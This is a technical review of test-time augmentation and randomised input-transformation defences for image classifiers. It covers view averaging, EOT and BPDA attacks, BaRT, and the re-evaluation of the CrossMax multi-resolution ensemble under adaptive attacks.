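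Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was also less successful than the gradient attacks on every wrapped model. If averaging had blocked the gradient, Square Attack should have outperformed them.

Less reassuringly, averaging adds 1.98 points against APGD-T across the seven CIFAR-10 models but only 0.67 against Square Attack. Averaging may make optimisation slightly harder for a gradient attack, in which case a better attack would remove part of the gain. The difference could also come from the perturbations themselves, because Square Attack adds uniform blocks of colour, which probably survive a mirror flip or a small shift better than a fine pixel pattern does. On ImageNet, averaging adds more against Square Attack (2.58 points) than against APGD-T (2.22). This result and the flat curve from 50 to 100 steps both count against the optimisation explanation. Restarts from many random points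 would be a useful further check.

### Which views to average

Pérez and colleagues tried 13 sets of views on each CIFAR model, and their main tables report the best or nearly the best result for each model. Because they used the test images to choose among the sets, the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. To show how optimistic they are, the table averages the detailed results over the seven CIFAR-10 models. It gives the gain in robust accuracy, in points, when TTE adds one to four crop positions to the original image.

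| Added views | 1 position | 2 positions | 3 positions | 4 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Flip and crops | 1.62 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 1.14 |
| Flip, crops and mirrored crops | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.98 | 1.85 |

A flip alone adds 1.37 points. Using the flip, three crops and their mirror images on every model would add 1.98 points, almost as much as the published 2.04. That set was itself the one that scored best on these images, but every set with mirrored crops adds at least 1.76. Choosing the best set therefore inflates the result only slightly. Discrepancies in the reported single-view accuracy matter more for some models. IN-Pret's is 54.92% in the main table and 55.31% in the detailed results, and using the higher figure cuts its gain from 1.51 points to 1.12.

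Most of the benefit comes from mirroring. Adding unmirrored crops to a flip can reduce the gain, perhaps because it lowers the share of mirrored views in the average. With the original, a flip and four crops, only one view in six is mirrored. Adding a mirrored copy of each crop restores the share to half, and the gain rises from 1.14 to 1.85 points.

Averaging lowered robust accuracy in six of the 130 combinations of model and view set on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.04 to 0.29 points. All six used two or four crops with no mirrored view, and the models affected were Gowal et al., AWP and IN-Pret. Pérez and colleagues write that every view set they studied helped. That is true of TRADES and Feature Denoising, the two models in their main comparison of view sets, but not of these three.

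Crops do better on ImageNet, perhaps partly because they come from a larger version of the photograph and have no artificial border. Against a 30-step PGD attack on Feature Denoising, adding one crop raised accuracy by 0.87 points, nearly as much as the 0.97 from a flip. The largest gain, 1.97 points, came from averaging over the original, a flip, four crops and four mirrored crops. The choice of attack affects accuracy much more than these choices of views. Without averaging, the model keeps 50.20% accuracy under this PGD attack and 4.23% under AutoAttack.

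Pérez and colleagues also tested all 81 possible crop positions with the smaller TRADES network. When the network saw only the crop, positions close to the original were best, and most one-pixel shifts gave slightly higher accuracy than the original image. When TTE averaged the crop with the original, the best crops for robustness were close to the corners of the padded image but not exactly in them. A useful additional view has to differ enough from the original to disturb the attack but still be easy for the network to recognise.

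### Views that the network hasn't seen in training

All seven models were trained with random flips and padded crops. Pérez and colleagues also tried views not used in training. They tried blurring because some studies link adversarial perturbations to fine detail, which a blur removes. With TRADES, adding a blurred view lowered robust accuracy by 2.90 to 7.40 points, depending on the filter, and clean accuracy by 3.33 to 8.14 points.

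They then trained a TRADES model without padded crops, and its robust accuracy was 48.64%. Adding one padded crop at test time lowered this to 47.04%. Adding four lowered it to 41.39% and reduced clean accuracy from 82.40% to 77.79%. Presumably the network had not learned to handle the black borders from the padding, so it classified the cropped views less reliably even without an attack.

Averaging can help even when the network wasn't trained on the same transformations, although Pérez and colleagues conclude that it helps "if and only if" the network was. In their own supplement, averaging predictions over an image and its mirror image raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES model trained without flips from 46.29% to 50.19%. This gain of 3.90 points is more than twice the 1.70 that a flip adds to ordinary TRADES. A mirrored horse still looks like a horse, so the network can classify it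 without having trained on mirrored images. Because the network also hadn't been trained to respond the same way to an image and its mirror image, its two responses probably differed more, which made it harder for the attacker to fool both. For averaging to help, the network must therefore be able to classify the view well, and training on that type of view is one way to achieve this.

### Why averaging can't replace adversarial training

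In the linear approximation used earlier, the damage an attacker can do under a per-pixel budget is proportional to $\|\bar g\|_1$, where $\bar g$ is the mean of the views' gradients $g_1, \dots, g_L$. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|\bar g\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|g_i\|_1 .$$

The averaged classifier is therefore never more sensitive than its views are on average, so averaging could help slightly against an attacker with full knowledge. But averaging does not shrink any of the $g_i$, whereas adversarial training makes the network itself less sensitive to the perturbation.

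The undefended CIFAR-10 network with TTE keeps 29.81% accuracy at 2/255, while every adversarially trained model in the table above keeps more than 50% at 8/255 without any averaging. Cohen and Giryes found a similar contrast when they averaged over 256 random views and used an attack that accounted for them. At about 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 5.12% accuracy and a TRADES network kept 70.40%. Their attack took only ten steps, so these figures aren't comparable with those under AutoAttack, but the small number of steps can't explain such a large gap between the two networks.

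Another way to use symmetry is to build it into the network. Averaging a classifier's predictions for an image and its mirror image makes the output exactly the same for both. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) instead use convolutional layers whose outputs change predictably when the image rotates or changes size. They report better accuracy than ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under PGD and a one-step gradient attack, without adversarial training. Their conclusion is stronger than their theory supports. They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the margin has the same length for an image and all its rotated copies. A classifier with this property is equally robust on all the copies, but that robustness may be low. Testing with AutoAttack would give better evidence of whether built-in symmetry achieves what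 averaging can't.

### Clean images that averaging gets wrong

The small changes in clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table are net figures, so many more predictions may have changed. Shanmugam and colleagues count the changes in both directions. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, averaging over 30 views raised accuracy from 69.37% to 71.02%. If 35% of the changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, in line with the share given earlier, and the rest did the opposite, averaging corrected the predictions for about 3.6% of all images and introduced errors for about 1.9%. A robustness test counts these new errors as failures even without an attack.

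Whether averaging corrects or spoils a prediction often depends on how the dataset labels the picture. A photograph of guacamole on a plate may be labelled "guacamole" or "plate", but cropping biases the prediction towards small or off-centre objects in both cases. The same problem arises when a picture contains two unrelated objects, such as a piano and a trombone. Cropping or enlarging a picture can also cause confusion between similar classes by removing the feature that distinguishes them. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, which is harder to judge after zooming in, and an Egyptian cat can look like a tabby when its fur is seen close up. Cropping helps with roses because their petal texture identifies them and is visible in almost any part of the flower.

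A larger and more varied set of views can lower accuracy. When Shanmugam and colleagues averaged over 128 views, including changes of contrast and brightness, the accuracy of a small CIFAR-100 network fell from 74.37% to 73.41%. Averaging over the 30 flips, crops and enlargements had raised it by 1.33 points.

Different camera angles can do much more damage. *Intelligent Multi-View Test Time Augmentation* (Ozturk, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) combined predictions from separate photographs of an object or face, or from MRI scans in different planes, rather than from transformed copies of one image. The networks had trained on a single standard angle. Adding a randomly chosen second angle lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of network and dataset, with an average loss of 8.7 points. Choosing the angle according to the network's uncertainty, and using it only when the first prediction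 was uncertain, raised accuracy by 1.73 points. That gain is probably overstated, since the accuracies appear to use the uncertainty threshold that worked best on the test images. The loss from random angles doesn't depend on that threshold, and again shows that adding views the network can't classify well can lower accuracy.

Shanmugam and colleagues replace the plain mean with learned weights. For view $m$ and class $k$, their method learns a weight $\theta_{mk} \ge 0$ and predicts

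$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} \theta_{mk}\, g_k(a_m(x)).$$

A simpler version uses one weight per view for all classes. The method fits the weights to labelled images by minimising the usual classification loss and leaves the network unchanged. On Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, mean accuracy across four networks is 90.27% without averaging over views, 90.68% with the plain mean and 91.71% with learned weights. Separate weights for each class are useful here because a crop that helps to identify a rose may cut out the features that identify another flower.

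On ImageNet, learned weights and the plain mean give practically the same accuracy, 73.26% and 73.27% over four networks. With a thousand classes and only about 25 labelled images for each, the method selected its simpler version. It learned to ignore every view with 10% enlargement. For a ResNet-50, it gave zero weight to all but 37 of the 128 views, so a user could save most of the computation. Learned weights didn't recover the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100, where they scored 73.18%, slightly below the plain mean. An earlier method that picks a few views one at a time reached 75.07%.

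Shanmugam and colleagues tested these weights only on clean images. The weighted sum is as easy to differentiate as the mean, so weighting the views does not hinder an attacker who knows the weights. Weights fitted to clean accuracy may also favour the wrong views for defence. Pérez and colleagues tested crop positions and found that the crops the network classified best on their own were close to the original, while those that added most robustness to the average were much further away.

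## Attacks on randomly chosen views

With fixed views, an attacker can follow the exact gradient of the averaged prediction. Several defences therefore draw new views for every image, in the hope that an attacker can't optimise against a crop or rotation that hasn't been chosen yet. Three became standard test cases: random resizing and padding (2017), random crops with related transformations (2017), and a "barrage" of 25 kinds of transformation (2019). All three showed large gains in their first published tests, but stronger attacks later removed most or all of those gains.

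### Random resizing, padding and cropping

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues resize a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a black 331×331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible views. The network classifies one of them and needs no retraining. On unattacked ImageNet pictures that every tested network had classified correctly, using a random view lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

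The three attackers tested all had the network's weights. One ignored the resizing, another optimised against a single view with the picture in the centre of the frame, and the last optimised against 21 fixed views at once. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an Inception-v3 network on fresh random views. FGSM takes one step, here of size 10/255, along the sign of the gradient, while DeepFool and CW search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

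| Attack | Defence ignored | One view | 21 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| CW | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

Knowing about the defence made almost no difference to an attacker who used only one view. The attack on 21 views was stronger, but it worked much better on those 21 than on the views the defender drew. Under the CW attack, accuracy was 0.6% on the attacker's views and 62.9% on the defender's. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all the views "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

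They also entered the defence in a 2017 competition, this time averaging an adversarially trained network's predictions over 30 random views, some of them mirrored. It scored 0.924 over 156 attacks, while the same kind of network without random views scored 0.773. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) lists it in second place.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) averaged predictions over 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels, each enlarged to 224×224. Each crop covers 16% of the picture, and accuracy on unattacked images fell from about 76% to 65%. The attack was non-adaptive: the attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the defence. The averaged predictions were right on 40% to 60% of the attacked images. From these and similar results, they concluded that randomness is "particularly crucial", because the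 attacker must find one perturbation that works on a distribution of images.

### The gradient of an average

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard method for finding such a perturbation. If the defender draws a transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

The gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient, because differentiation is linear and the distribution of transformations doesn't depend on the image. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which views the defender draws. At each step, the attacker draws $m$ views of their own, computes a gradient through each and averages the gradients.

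The standard deviation of the mean gradient over $m$ sampled views falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ and doesn't depend on how many views are possible. PGD uses only the sign of each entry in this gradient. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the mean gradient is a fifth of the standard deviation between views, and that the noise is roughly normal. One view then gives the right sign 58% of the time, ten views 74% and a hundred views 98%.

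Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT against random resizing and padding. Accuracy fell from the 32.8% in the table to 0.0%, even with a smaller perturbation budget of about 8/255 instead of 10/255. They counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. A perturbation that fooled 90% of the views would fail this test about two times in three, so theirs must have fooled nearly all of them, leaving almost no matching penny gap. They attribute the weakness of the 21-view attack to overfitting to those views, which EOT avoids by drawing new ones at every step.

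Athalye and colleagues say a defence has "obfuscated gradients" if it is designed to keep the attacker from getting a useful gradient, although adversarial perturbations still exist. Randomness is one cause, because the gradient from a single draw is noisy. Other causes are steps with no gradient or a misleading one, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of the nine defences they studied from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, relied on one of these effects. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

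They also list warning signs: a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, an attacker with only query access beats one who has the gradients, accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation is unlimited, or random guessing finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss. Xie and colleagues' results show the first sign, since one-step FGSM did better than CW. This may be partly because a new view easily undoes the minimal perturbations of CW and DeepFool, whereas FGSM uses its whole budget.

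### Steps without a usable gradient

Guo and colleagues also tested transformations that EOT alone can't handle. Reducing an image to three bits per colour rounds each value to one of eight levels, so a tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. JPEG compression also involves rounding. Two more elaborate methods rebuild the image. Total variance minimisation keeps a random set of pixels and fits a smooth picture to them, while image quilting pieces together small patches from clean photographs.

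Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round such a step. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to obtain its output, but replaces the difficult step $g$ with a differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which is reasonable when $g$ returns nearly the same picture:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

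The attacker transforms the image, computes the gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often takes more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real transformation. Athalye and colleagues found that using an approximation of the transformation in both the forward and backward passes was far less effective against some defences and failed completely against others.

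They defeated random crops with EOT, bit reduction and JPEG compression with BPDA, and the two rebuilding methods with EOT and BPDA combined. Even the strongest defence fell to 0% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar pattern in networks that label every pixel of a street scene or photograph. Transforming the image helped considerably against attacks that ignored the transformation, but only marginally against attacks that included it.

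### BaRT and the quality of the stand-in

Raff and colleagues' Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT, 2019) applies a random selection of transformations to each image, in random order and at random strengths. The transformations include noise, blurs, colour changes, JPEG compression, crops and swirls. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that Raff and colleagues originally claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. Their evaluation attacked the model through the defence, using BPDA to approximate the gradients. For this, they trained a small network to imitate each transformation.

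Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its original code wasn't public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each view went through ten transformations, and the attack took 40 steps at 16/255. The table shows accuracy in percent for nearly the full set of transformations and for the differentiable ones alone.

| Gradient through the transformations | Nearly full set | Differentiable only |
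|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Trained imitations | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.24 | 26.06 |

Attacks that used networks trained to imitate the transformations worked worse than attacks that treated the transformations as if they did nothing. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on nearby input pixels, while a crop can move part of the picture much further. Attackers also chain ten imitations together, so one bad gradient can make the rest inaccurate.

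Surviving a BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when the attack also uses EOT. Hill and colleagues' defence cleans the image with 1,500 random steps before an ordinary network classifies it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 78.91% accuracy when the attacker ignored the cleaning and 54.90% under BPDA with EOT. The BPDA attack treated the whole cleaning process as the identity, so the defence's true robust accuracy may be lower.

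Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defence of this type, using an automated search to tune the transformations for robustness. The resulting defence used 18 differentiable types of transformation, applied up to 14 of them to each view, and averaged class probabilities over 20 views. On Imagenette, its clean accuracy was 89.04%. A standard EOT attack reduced this to 70.79%, and their own attack to 6.34%. Two adversarially trained networks without random views kept 37.10% and 33.19%.

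The two attacks differ mainly in how they deal with gradient noise. The standard one computes a cross-entropy loss for each view and averages the losses. The stronger one averages the logits and then maximises the highest wrong logit minus the true one, which weights all views equally. With a separate cross-entropy loss for each view, the gradient is largest for views that the attack has already fooled and close to zero for those that are still confidently correct, which are the ones the attacker most needs to change. The stronger attack also uses momentum, which smooths out the noise by carrying over part of each earlier step. It also emphasises gradients through the network's skip connections, because perturbations built from them transfer better between views. All of these changes strengthened the attack, which left 51% accuracy without momentum and 23% with momentum but without the other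 changes.

Drawing more views per step did not make up for a poor choice of loss. With 200 attack steps, going from 5 to 20 views per step lowered accuracy from 70.67% to 62.48% when the attack used the averaged logits, but accuracy stayed at about 75% with the standard loss. AutoAttack combined with EOT was weaker than either attack and left accuracy at 85.46%. It usually stops attacking an image after the first wrong prediction, which a random classifier can make by chance.

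On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the tuned defence kept 29.91% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 45.30% for adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested each group of transformations separately on Imagenette. Flips, crops and other geometric changes, which are closest to the views in the earlier sections, kept 0.83% accuracy. Noise kept the most, at 8.35%.

### When ordinary PGD is enough

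Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether earlier adaptive attacks had needed EOT. They repeated those attacks with one random view per step instead of many. This is ordinary PGD on the defended classifier, so the attacker knows about the defence but makes no adjustment for its randomness.

The earlier attack on random resizing and padding used 1,000 steps with 30 views each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues succeeded on every image with 200 gradients. Their attack on Guo and colleagues' defence succeeded on 99.0% of images with 1,000 steps of one view each. Attacks on three other defences took between 500 and 40,000 steps and succeeded on at least 96.1% of images. Gao and colleagues also tested a defence that used random rotations of ImageNet pictures by up to 90° in either direction. At 8/255, the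 attack succeeded every time, both with ten steps of five views each and with 50 steps of one view each.

Many small steps average out the noise in the same way as many views per step. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard bound on the error of noisy gradient methods. With $T$ steps, $m$ views per step and gradient noise $\sigma$, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{mT}} .$$

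The noise term depends only on the total number of gradients, $mT$. In the earlier example, one view gives the right sign for the pixel value 58% of the time. Over 1,000 small steps, about 580 go the right way and 420 the wrong way, so the pixel value moves a net distance of about 160 steps in the right direction.

EOT starts to help when the randomness is much stronger. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range and tried to make the network predict a particular wrong class. They compared two attacks that each used 1,000 gradients per image. Taking 100 steps with ten views each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while taking 1,000 steps with one view each succeeded on 34.8%. The bound doesn't predict this difference, but it assumes a smooth, convex problem and a suitable step size, whereas PGD on a network takes steps of fixed size that use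 only the signs of the gradient.

Most of the defences had much less randomness than that. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from breaking a speech recognition defence that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't depend on it in a principled way.

### Invariance and robustness

A defender could add more randomness, but the network then has to classify heavily altered pictures. The usual solution is to train it on such pictures until its predictions stop depending on the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection. If the classifier gave the same answer for every transformed copy of every possible image, attacking it with the defence would be the same as attacking it without.

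They illustrate the trade-off with a problem in one dimension. Two equally common classes produce numbers from normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, which shifts the inputs as well as scattering them. Retraining moves the decision boundary to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the effect of the scatter. For an attacker who can move each number by 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these percentages:

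| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noisy classifier without retraining does best and each step towards invariance reduces the advantage. But that classifier has the lowest robust accuracy of the four. It scores well in the last column because the noise already makes it misclassify the inputs that were easiest to attack, and the column excludes these. In this example, retraining for invariance raises both clean and robust accuracy. The figures therefore give less support to a trade-off between robustness and invariance than to Gao and colleagues' broader conclusion that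 the apparent robustness of such defences comes from errors they introduce.

Their experiments on Imagenette also leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, but the main result doesn't depend on this. They applied up to six BaRT transformations to each image. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%, so almost no robust accuracy can have remained. With Gaussian noise, fine-tuning also made attacks much more successful, though the defence still had some effect.

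However, good clean accuracy requires invariance only on real images, and training on transformed photographs doesn't guarantee it on attacked ones. Gao and colleagues recognise this possibility and suggest that future defences should aim for predictions that vary only when an image is adversarial. The tests of fixed views suggest that predictions on attacked images still vary a little after training. Including a mirror image in the average still helped a network trained with flips, though, as expected from the argument, less than half as much as it helped one trained without them.

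The last row of the table also depends on the example being simple enough that a vote over noisy copies restores the original decision boundary exactly. In a neural network, the vote can produce a different boundary, and randomised smoothing uses this to prove robustness for networks trained on noisy images.

### How many draws a verdict needs

Hill and colleagues argue that a defence that averages over random views should be judged by its mean output over all possible views, which does not depend on the views drawn. Otherwise, an unlucky set of draws can make an image look adversarial. Evaluators commonly used either a single draw or the same 10 to 30 draws that the attack used for its gradients, which Hill and colleagues consider too few for borderline images.

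A short calculation shows how the required number grows. Let $\mu$ be the mean lead of the true class over its strongest rival, and $s$ the standard deviation of that lead between views. With $H$ draws, the average picks the wrong class with a probability of about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt{H}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ is a fifth of $s$, the chance of a wrong verdict is 26% with ten draws and 0.7% with 150. To keep it at 1%, the tester needs about $5.4\,(s/\mu)^2$ draws, which is 135 in this case but nearly 2,200 if the lead is a twentieth of $s$.

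An attacker who tests the image after each of 100 steps, and stops at the first wrong answer, may mistake a chance error for a successful attack. Even if the chance of such an error is only 0.7% per check, the attack would appear to succeed about half the time without any real change in the image's mean output. A tester can avoid this by settling on the final image before classifying it again with new draws. Hill and colleagues found 150 draws stable enough for several hundred attack steps on their defence, and Gao and colleagues took a majority vote over 500.

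A deployed system may be able to compute only ten or twenty views per image, so random errors will affect real users. These errors also occur on clean images, so the deployed system's clean accuracy should include them. To account for the randomness, Sitawarin and colleagues create each adversarial image once, classify it ten times with separate sets of 20 views, and report the average accuracy. They note that a different attack would be needed under a threat model where the attacker succeeds by causing one error in several attempts.

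### Attackers who can only send queries

Random views may be more useful against an attacker who has no gradients and can send only a limited number of queries. Gao and colleagues accept that the noise makes the search harder in this setting. They add that an attacker may still work out the transformations from the model's answers and then average over them on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing the distribution of transformations.

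*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still includes random transformations among "plug-and-play" defences against attackers who search by reading the model's scores. It warns that transforming the input can change the prediction on clean images, a problem a defender can avoid by altering only the scores that the attacker sees. There seem to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 of random resizing, random crops or BaRT against an attacker with full knowledge, so the results from 2018 and 2022 remain the most recent evidence on them.

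## A multi-resolution ensemble and its re-evaluation

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence built on noisy, shifted copies of the image. It combined predictions using a rule designed to resist an attacker, rather than a plain mean. When tested with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised classifiers, the defence appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and to beat them on CIFAR-100, without any adversarial training of its own. Within six months, a stronger attack had removed most of the measured robustness.

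### Four copies and many layers

The defence copies a 32×32 image at four resolutions (32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels) and enlarges the copies to a common size. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the human eye, which makes small involuntary movements and sees less sharply away from the centre of view. The network receives the copies as a single stack with 12 colour channels instead of three and learns to classify the whole stack, rather than each copy separately as in view averaging.

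The ensemble consists of the network's layers. A probe, which is a small linear classifier, can predict the class from any layer's activations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of an ordinary ResNet152 (a network with 152 layers) at 8/255 and found that only the probes on the last few layers lost much accuracy. When they attacked the probe on one layer, that probe's accuracy dropped to zero, but layers far from it were mostly unaffected. They therefore combined the predictions from many layers into a "self-ensemble".

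This evidence has the same limitation as a non-adaptive attack on views. It shows that a perturbation made for one layer often fails on others, but not that one made for all of them would fail. Since every layer attacked individually could be fooled, the defence depends on how much the layers require conflicting changes to the image and on how it combines their predictions.

### How CrossMax combines predictions

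A mean of logits lets one overconfident member decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If $z_{ik}$ is predictor $i$'s logit for class $k$, CrossMax computes

$$a_{ik} = z_{ik} - \max_j z_{ij}, \qquad b_{ik} = a_{ik} - \max_l a_{lk}.$$

The first subtraction sets the score of each predictor's top-scoring class to zero. The second compares each predictor's score for a class with the highest score that any predictor gave that class. The final score for a class is the median of its $b$ values. For layers, which differ in quality, CrossMax takes a high-ranking value instead, usually the third highest. ETH-DISCO's *self ensembling resnet152*, an independent reimplementation, reports that taking the second highest changes results by only about 1–2%.

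The table shows the result of applying CrossMax with the median to the earlier example, in which an attacker raises one dog logit to 9. Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and fox.

| Predictor | Logits | After the first subtraction | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacked) | 2, 9, 1 | −7, 0, −8 | −7, 0, −6 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 3 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, 0 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 2 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, −1 |
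| Combined | Mean: 4, 4.67, 2 | | Median: 0, −2, −1 |

The mean gives dog, while CrossMax gives cat. Raising predictor 1's dog logit from 9 to 100 would not change the CrossMax result, so CrossMax prevents a single predictor from deciding the outcome.

The second subtraction also has the strange side effect of favouring classes that get similar scores from different predictors. Fox therefore finishes ahead of dog, although it has the lowest mean logit and no predictor ranks it first. If all the predictors gave the same logits, every class would score zero and CrossMax couldn't distinguish between the classes.

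The gradient causes more trouble for an attacker. Cat's final score is zero because predictors 2 and 3 both rank it first, and it stays zero under any small change to the logits, so its gradient is also zero. Dog's final score depends only on predictor 3, so it provides no gradient through predictor 2. Fox's score depends on both, but following its gradient makes predictor 2 more confident of cat, which helps the defender. The mean, by contrast, has a useful gradient through all three predictors.

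Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw part of this as an advantage. They describe a "cat-and-mouse-like" situation in which the predictor that supplies a class's final score can change whenever the attacker makes progress. As with other obfuscated gradients, this makes the attack harder but does not rule out adversarial images.

In their tests with ten separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, CrossMax kept 22% accuracy at 4/255, while a plain median kept 4%. Leaving out either subtraction, or reversing their order, also gave 4% or less. These figures don't show whether CrossMax is more robust or gives the attack a less useful gradient.

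### The robustness first claimed

For their main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned ResNet152 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The strongest version combined self-ensembles from three training runs. For adversarial training, they used images attacked with a single gradient step at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and model | Adversarial training | Clean | Robust, as claimed | Left after both attacks |
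|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network alone | No | 89.17 | 41.44 | 21.88 |
| CIFAR-10, self-ensemble | No | 87.14 | 53.12 | 43.75 |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | No | 90.20 | 71.88 | 68.75 |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | Yes | 87.00 | 78.13 | 72.65 |
| CIFAR-100, network alone | No | 65.70 | 25.00 | 13.28 |
| CIFAR-100, self-ensemble | No | 65.71 | 46.29 | 30.08 |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | No | 67.71 | 48.16 | 37.32 |
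| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | Yes | 61.17 | 51.28 | 43.04 |

The best models on RobustBench at the time had a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their adversarially trained ensembles beat these by about five and nine points. In his post *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort also claimed that they used 100 to 1,000 times less computation. He criticised adversarial training for removing wrong classifications one at a time, which he thought could never work for larger images and more classes.

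The two columns of robust accuracy seem to differ because the claimed figures come from classifying the finished adversarial images again, with new random noise. The last column follows AutoAttack's usual count, which RobustBench also uses. By that count, the adversarially trained ensembles were roughly level with the leaderboard, and those without adversarial training were about five points behind on both datasets.

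Neither column is a reliable estimate for a random classifier. The stricter count includes chance errors, while the claimed figures are inflated because AutoAttack usually stops at the first such error, as in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. The CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet152 models also come from only 128 images, so their standard error is almost four points.

### Attack images that people can read

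Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that their results were credible because attacks on their network looked like the target class, whereas attacks on an ordinary network usually look like noise. Starting from a plain grey image and following the gradient towards "apple" for 400 steps produced a recognisable apple. An attack on a photograph of a pear added an edge that divided it into two apples, and another attack turned an elephant into a green, spiky dinosaur. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network gave only suggestive patterns under the same procedure.

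They proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which is that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically make sense to people. The idea is plausible, because an attacker who has to draw an apple to make the model answer "apple" can do little with changes too small to see.

However, the attacks on photographs could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, which is 16 times the standard budget of 8/255, and those on grey images had no stated limit. A network that responds to recognisable shapes at that scale may still be vulnerable to changes within 8/255 that look like noise. Taking gradient steps towards one class is also only one way to search for adversarial images, and another method may find different ones.

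Another experiment in the same paper weakens the argument further. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures from seven ImageNet classifiers and from CLIP, none of which had any special defence. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and added noise and random shifts during the search. For CLIP, a plain full-resolution perturbation looked like noise, random shifts made shapes visible, and patterns at all resolutions gave a clear picture. The defence builds similar resolutions, noise and shifts into the model, so its attack images may look meaningful for the same reason, whether or not the model is robust.

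### The stronger attack

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the apparent robustness to gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients. Both the random noise and the CrossMax rule made it hard for AutoAttack to find a useful direction.

Their attack replaces CrossMax with a plain mean while computing the perturbation, then tests the finished image on the real defence. This avoids the flat and misleading gradients described above, and it works if a perturbation that fools the mean also fools CrossMax. The attack uses EOT to handle the noise and shifts, and takes more steps than the standard one. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with a hinge loss on the margin, which keeps its gradient when the classifier is very confident.

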